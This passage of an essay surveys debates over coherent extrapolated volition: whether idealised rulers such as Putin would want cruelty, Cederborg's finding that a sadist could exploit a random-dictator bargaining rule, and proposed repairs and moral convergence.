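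They also disagreed about religious zealots who want sinners to burn in hell. Habryka expects that nearly everyone who knew all the facts would give up their false beliefs and, with them, the wish for hell. Ruthenis replied that the wish may have become part of a person's idea of a just world, in which case it could outlast his belief in God. Immanuel Kant offers some support for this, as a careful thinker who valued punishment for its own sake. He wrote in 1797 that even a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, although nobody would remain to be deterred. But he wanted the penalty to match the crime and forbade any mistreatment of the condemned man, so his view falls far short of endorsing endless torture.

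### Selfish and indifferent rulers

A ruler could waste the future without being a sadist. Ruthenis imagines a selfish dictator who sees no point in creating a vast civilisation. He stores up resources to prolong his own life and keeps a small court whose members live and die at his whim. Suppose the universe could support a million inhabited worlds and the court occupies one. The court's misery would be a tiny part of the whole if the other 999,999 worlds were thriving, but if they are empty, the court is the only society that exists.

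Habryka answers that nearly everyone wants children, and wants those children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe. This is a good point about people who expect to die, but a ruler who expects to live for ever has less use for heirs. He may even see them as rivals, as the Ottoman sultan Mehmed III saw his nineteen brothers, whom he had strangled when he took the throne in 1595.

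Another commenter worried more about ordinary indifference, since most people care about only some of those they affect. Someone who loved wild nature and did not mind that animals in it starve or get eaten alive might reproduce it on planet after planet. Habryka generally answers such worries by arguing that even a tiny amount of concern would be enough to avoid suffering when doing so takes few resources. This answer works for meat, because people want the meat and not the cow, but it works less well for wilderness, where the animals are part of what the person wants.

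Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Putin might not reflect at all. People dislike changing their minds, and he might ignore an AI whose advice implied that he had been wrong. Habryka replied that Putin understands the value of intelligence, and that over centuries he would have to work at staying the same. But somebody else pointed out that a man can become much cleverer without questioning his values, and may then decide to lock them in. Habryka accepts that in most realistic cases where Putin gained such power, the outcome would be much less wise than the one he describes. His essay about an idealised Putin therefore gives little reassurance about the actual one.

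### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Habryka says that whenever he has looked into reports of people who enjoy hurting others, or who care about nobody, he has found the evidence weak, and he thinks people are too eager to find monsters. He expects psychopathy to be a matter of degree, like most things in biology. Steven Byrnes replied that the scale may run from compassion through indifference to pleasure in someone's pain, so even if psychopathy is a matter of degree, some people may still enjoy hurting others. Another commenter cited prosecutions of people who blackmail children into harming themselves and tell one another how much they enjoy it.

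Psychologists have found that milder cruelty is fairly common. In 2013 Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus offered 71 students a choice of unpleasant tasks, and about a quarter chose to drop live woodlice into a grinder, not knowing that a hidden barrier protected the animals. Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire were more likely to choose this task. The experiment shows that some people will choose a cruel task they could avoid, but not whether they would still choose it after careful thought.

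In a 2008 experiment by Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert, people who had the chance to punish a player who had cheated them in a game felt worse afterwards than people who had no such chance. Others had predicted that punishing the player would make people feel better. If people want revenge because they expect relief, better information should weaken the wish, which would be a success for thin idealisation.

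However, not everyone who wants revenge is looking for relief. One of Habryka's commenters distinguished things people want only while they enjoy them, such as watching films, from things they want even when they don't enjoy them, such as looking after a sick child. He thought lording it over others was mostly of the first kind, but would not bet the world on it. Someone who agrees with Kant about the last murderer wants punishment in the second way, so finding it unpleasant would not change his mind.

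Habryka suggested a survey to find out whether people would want to keep false beliefs, and said his argument would be harder to make if many did. A survey would record only what people say now, before the reflection he has in mind. It might be more useful to study people whose circumstances have changed, such as former members of violent movements. The case of Zhang Hongbing, who denounced his mother during the Cultural Revolution, supports Habryka, but researchers would also need to find the people who kept hating after they became safe and free.

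The rest of the dispute is moral. Habryka puts the chance that Putin actively wants people to suffer at about 3%. Suppose his future would be worth +1 if he has no such wish and −H if he does, with an empty universe worth 0. The expected value is 0.97 − 0.03H, which is negative once H is more than about 32. So two people who accept Habryka's 3% could still disagree about whether extinction would be better, because they weigh the badness of the worst futures against the goodness of the best ones differently.

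His commenters disagreed about this. One would prefer no future at all to a new paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka compared refusing such bargains to refusing a wonderful life because it would include a tenth of a second of torture every 10,000 years. His opponent answered that endless torture may be worse than any number of isolated tenths of a second. This seems a fair reply, since dread and despair take time to develop.

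The verdict also depends on whose values are used to judge the future. A reader of *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* asked whether to judge possible futures by the reader's own values or by the average of what humanity would want on reflection. Habryka uses his own values to judge Putin's future, and a negative utilitarian could reach the opposite verdict from the same facts. Another post on the subject, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, appeared on LessWrong in May 2026.

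### How one person in a hundred could take everything

Someone choosing a single ruler may accept a 3% risk if the alternative is extinction. Thomas Cederborg found that having the AI consult everybody could increase the risk under one version of coherent extrapolated volition, although one might expect most people to outvote the sadists.

In this version, each person's extrapolated self sends a delegate to a kind of parliament, where the delegates bargain over the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had devised the model for people unsure which moral theory is true, with delegates representing the theories. Yudkowsky illustrates its appeal on Arbital with the treatment of animals. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, so a small number of vegans who strongly opposed it could prevent it by trading away their influence on other questions.

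Bargainers need to know what happens if they fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, a delegate chosen at random would then decide everything. This looks fair because everyone has an equal chance, and it stops a majority from ignoring small groups, but it is also very useful to anyone who wants other people to suffer.

Suppose there are 100 people. If the parliament fails, 99 of them would each use absolute power to create a future worth +1 to everyone. The last would create a hell worth −100 to the others. The expected value of a failed negotiation, for the 99, is

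0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

The 99 therefore do better by accepting any outcome they value above −0.01. The hundredth person can demand all the resources in the universe and offer only to leave everyone else unharmed. The 99 value that outcome at 0, so they gain by accepting it even though they give up all the resources.

The hundredth person must also prefer the deal, so he has to want the resources for something besides hurting people. If he wanted only to make the others miserable, his gains would be exactly their losses. No deal could then make both sides better off, and the 99 could not expect to do better than −0.01.

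His bargaining power depends on how bad his hell would be for the others. If it is worth −50 to them, a failed negotiation is worth 0.49, so he could still claim about half of what they might have had. If it is worth −1,000, a failed negotiation is worth −9.01, and they would agree to a future nine times as bad as the best future is good if that were the only way to avoid the lottery. When sadists are rarer, the hell has to be worse to give them the same power. With one sadist in a million people, a failed negotiation becomes worthless to the others when his hell is about a million times as bad as their best future is good. Nobody knows whether such a ratio is possible, but an AI that could keep people alive and in pain indefinitely might get much closer to it than any human torturer has.

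The sadist's advantage depends on his cruelty being sincere, because the AI works out what he would want on reflection. Someone who only pretended to be cruel would gain nothing. Habryka's question about what survives reflection therefore matters a great deal here, since Cederborg's problem would disappear if everyone's cruelty disappeared under extrapolation.

Yudkowsky accepted the point in a note added to Arbital in 2023, writing that anyone who could not reliably spot this flaw, potentially including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out coherent extrapolated volition. The flaw had gone unnoticed for years even though people discussing the proposal were looking for problems. Cederborg concludes that other reasonable-sounding proposals may lead to outcomes worse than extinction that nobody has noticed, and on this evidence he seems right to worry.

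### Possible repairs

The problem remains if each person gets a hundredth of the universe instead of one chance in a hundred of ruling all of it. If the sadist can do 100 times as much harm as others can do good with the same resources, the other 99 shares produce 0.99 units of good and his produces one unit of harm. The total is again −0.01. A rule against bringing other people into his share would protect everyone already alive, but he might create new victims there.

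The AI could instead do nothing if the delegates disagree. The sadist could then threaten to withhold a good future, but not to impose hell. But if every delegate has to consent, any one of them can block everything, sadist or not. Cederborg imagines a believer who thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. The believer would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, because he does not want an unethical machine to decide the fate of the world. He is not bargaining, so the others cannot win his consent by offering him something else. A majority vote would override his veto, but it would expose minorities to a selfish majority.

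Yudkowsky's fallback, which requires some concern for others, would exclude the sadist. It might not exclude the believer, who could care deeply about everyone's soul and believe that justice requires punishment. A designer who wanted to exclude him too would have to decide in advance that his view of justice is wrong.

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, published in January 2025, Cederborg argues that the problem affects any AI designed to do what a group wants, not just one that follows the rules of a particular parliament. A group has no mind of its own, so what it "wants" depends on the rule for combining its members' wishes, and a rule that is fair to every member can still produce something dreadful for each of them. He proposes giving each person real influence over whether the AI adopts preferences that concern her. A sadist could still help decide many other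 things, but a woman he wanted to torture would have a say in whether the AI adopted that wish.

This protects people better than the other repairs, and it doesn't require anyone to judge which values are corrupt. But someone has to decide which preferences concern whom, and an opponent of interracial marriage might insist that his neighbours' marriage concerns him. People who do not exist yet also have no delegate, so the rule would not protect people whom a sadist created in order to hurt them.

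### Whether reflection would bring agreement on the good

Bargaining would matter less if reflection led nearly everyone to the same good values. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether it would. They had already argued that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value possible, but they do not think this makes such futures unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. People might likewise reach one of these futures if enough of them aimed at it.

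The comparison shows that a narrow target can be reachable, but engineers can tell when they have missed it, because an aeroplane that doesn't work fails to take off whatever its designer believes. Moral thinkers have no such test, so a society that reflects its way to a bad conclusion may be happy with it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would both recognise what is best and be moved to pursue it. They put more hope in trade between people who keep different values. For example, if one group cares only about what happens near Earth and another about total happiness, wherever it occurs, the first could take the nearby stars and the second the distant galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted without either changing its values.

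Trade works this well only if people want different things. A commenter on Arbital argued that enormous wealth would end most conflict if people wanted only happy, normal lives, but that many also care what the whole world is like, and those wishes compete for the same resources. Threats are another danger, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also recognise. In Cederborg's parliament, for example, the most valuable thing anyone can offer in a trade is a promise not to create hell.

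Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* considers how many different value systems the people in power should have. More diversity allows more trade and probably improves reflection, but it makes conflict more likely. If one person in a hundred is a sadist, a single ruler chosen at random has a 1% chance of being one, whereas a council of a hundred has about a 63% chance of including at least one. The council is still safer if its other members can restrain him. Under a random-dictator rule, where one member chosen at random decides, they would have to offer him something in return for not acting on his sadism.

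Wei Dai, who had come to fear that the West might have its own Cultural Revolution, has also given the desire for status as another reason to doubt that reflection would go well. In *Managing risks while trying to do good* he argued that people who want to be seen doing good have a motive to play down the harm their plans might do. A reader objected that among people who work on AI safety, worrying about risk wins respect and funding, so those who care most about status should be the most cautious. Both could be right, since people who seek status tend to do whatever their own group rewards. Another reader thought the worst cases could be explained without status, because many horrors were the work of people who sincerely tried to do good and largely achieved what they set out to do.

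The desire for status is also a reason to doubt Habryka's hope that abundance would make rulers kinder. An AI could give everyone food, safety and a very long life, but it could not give everyone a higher rank than everyone else. If idealised people still cared about rank, they might agree on whatever opinions won admiration and mistake their agreement for moral progress.

Wei Dai's other concern is metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophical reasoning works and why anyone should trust it. Philosophers can't check an argument about what is good the way mathematicians check a proof, step by step. So even if an AI could predict exactly what Putin would conclude after a thousand years of thought, nobody would know how to tell whether he had reasoned well. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* credited Wei Dai with a related point, that many people have little of the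 analytical tradition they would need to begin reflecting in this way. The commenter added that some people in Britain, America and Switzerland have no interest in it either. An AI would have to teach such people how to reflect before it could extrapolate their values, and how it taught them might largely determine what they ended up wanting.
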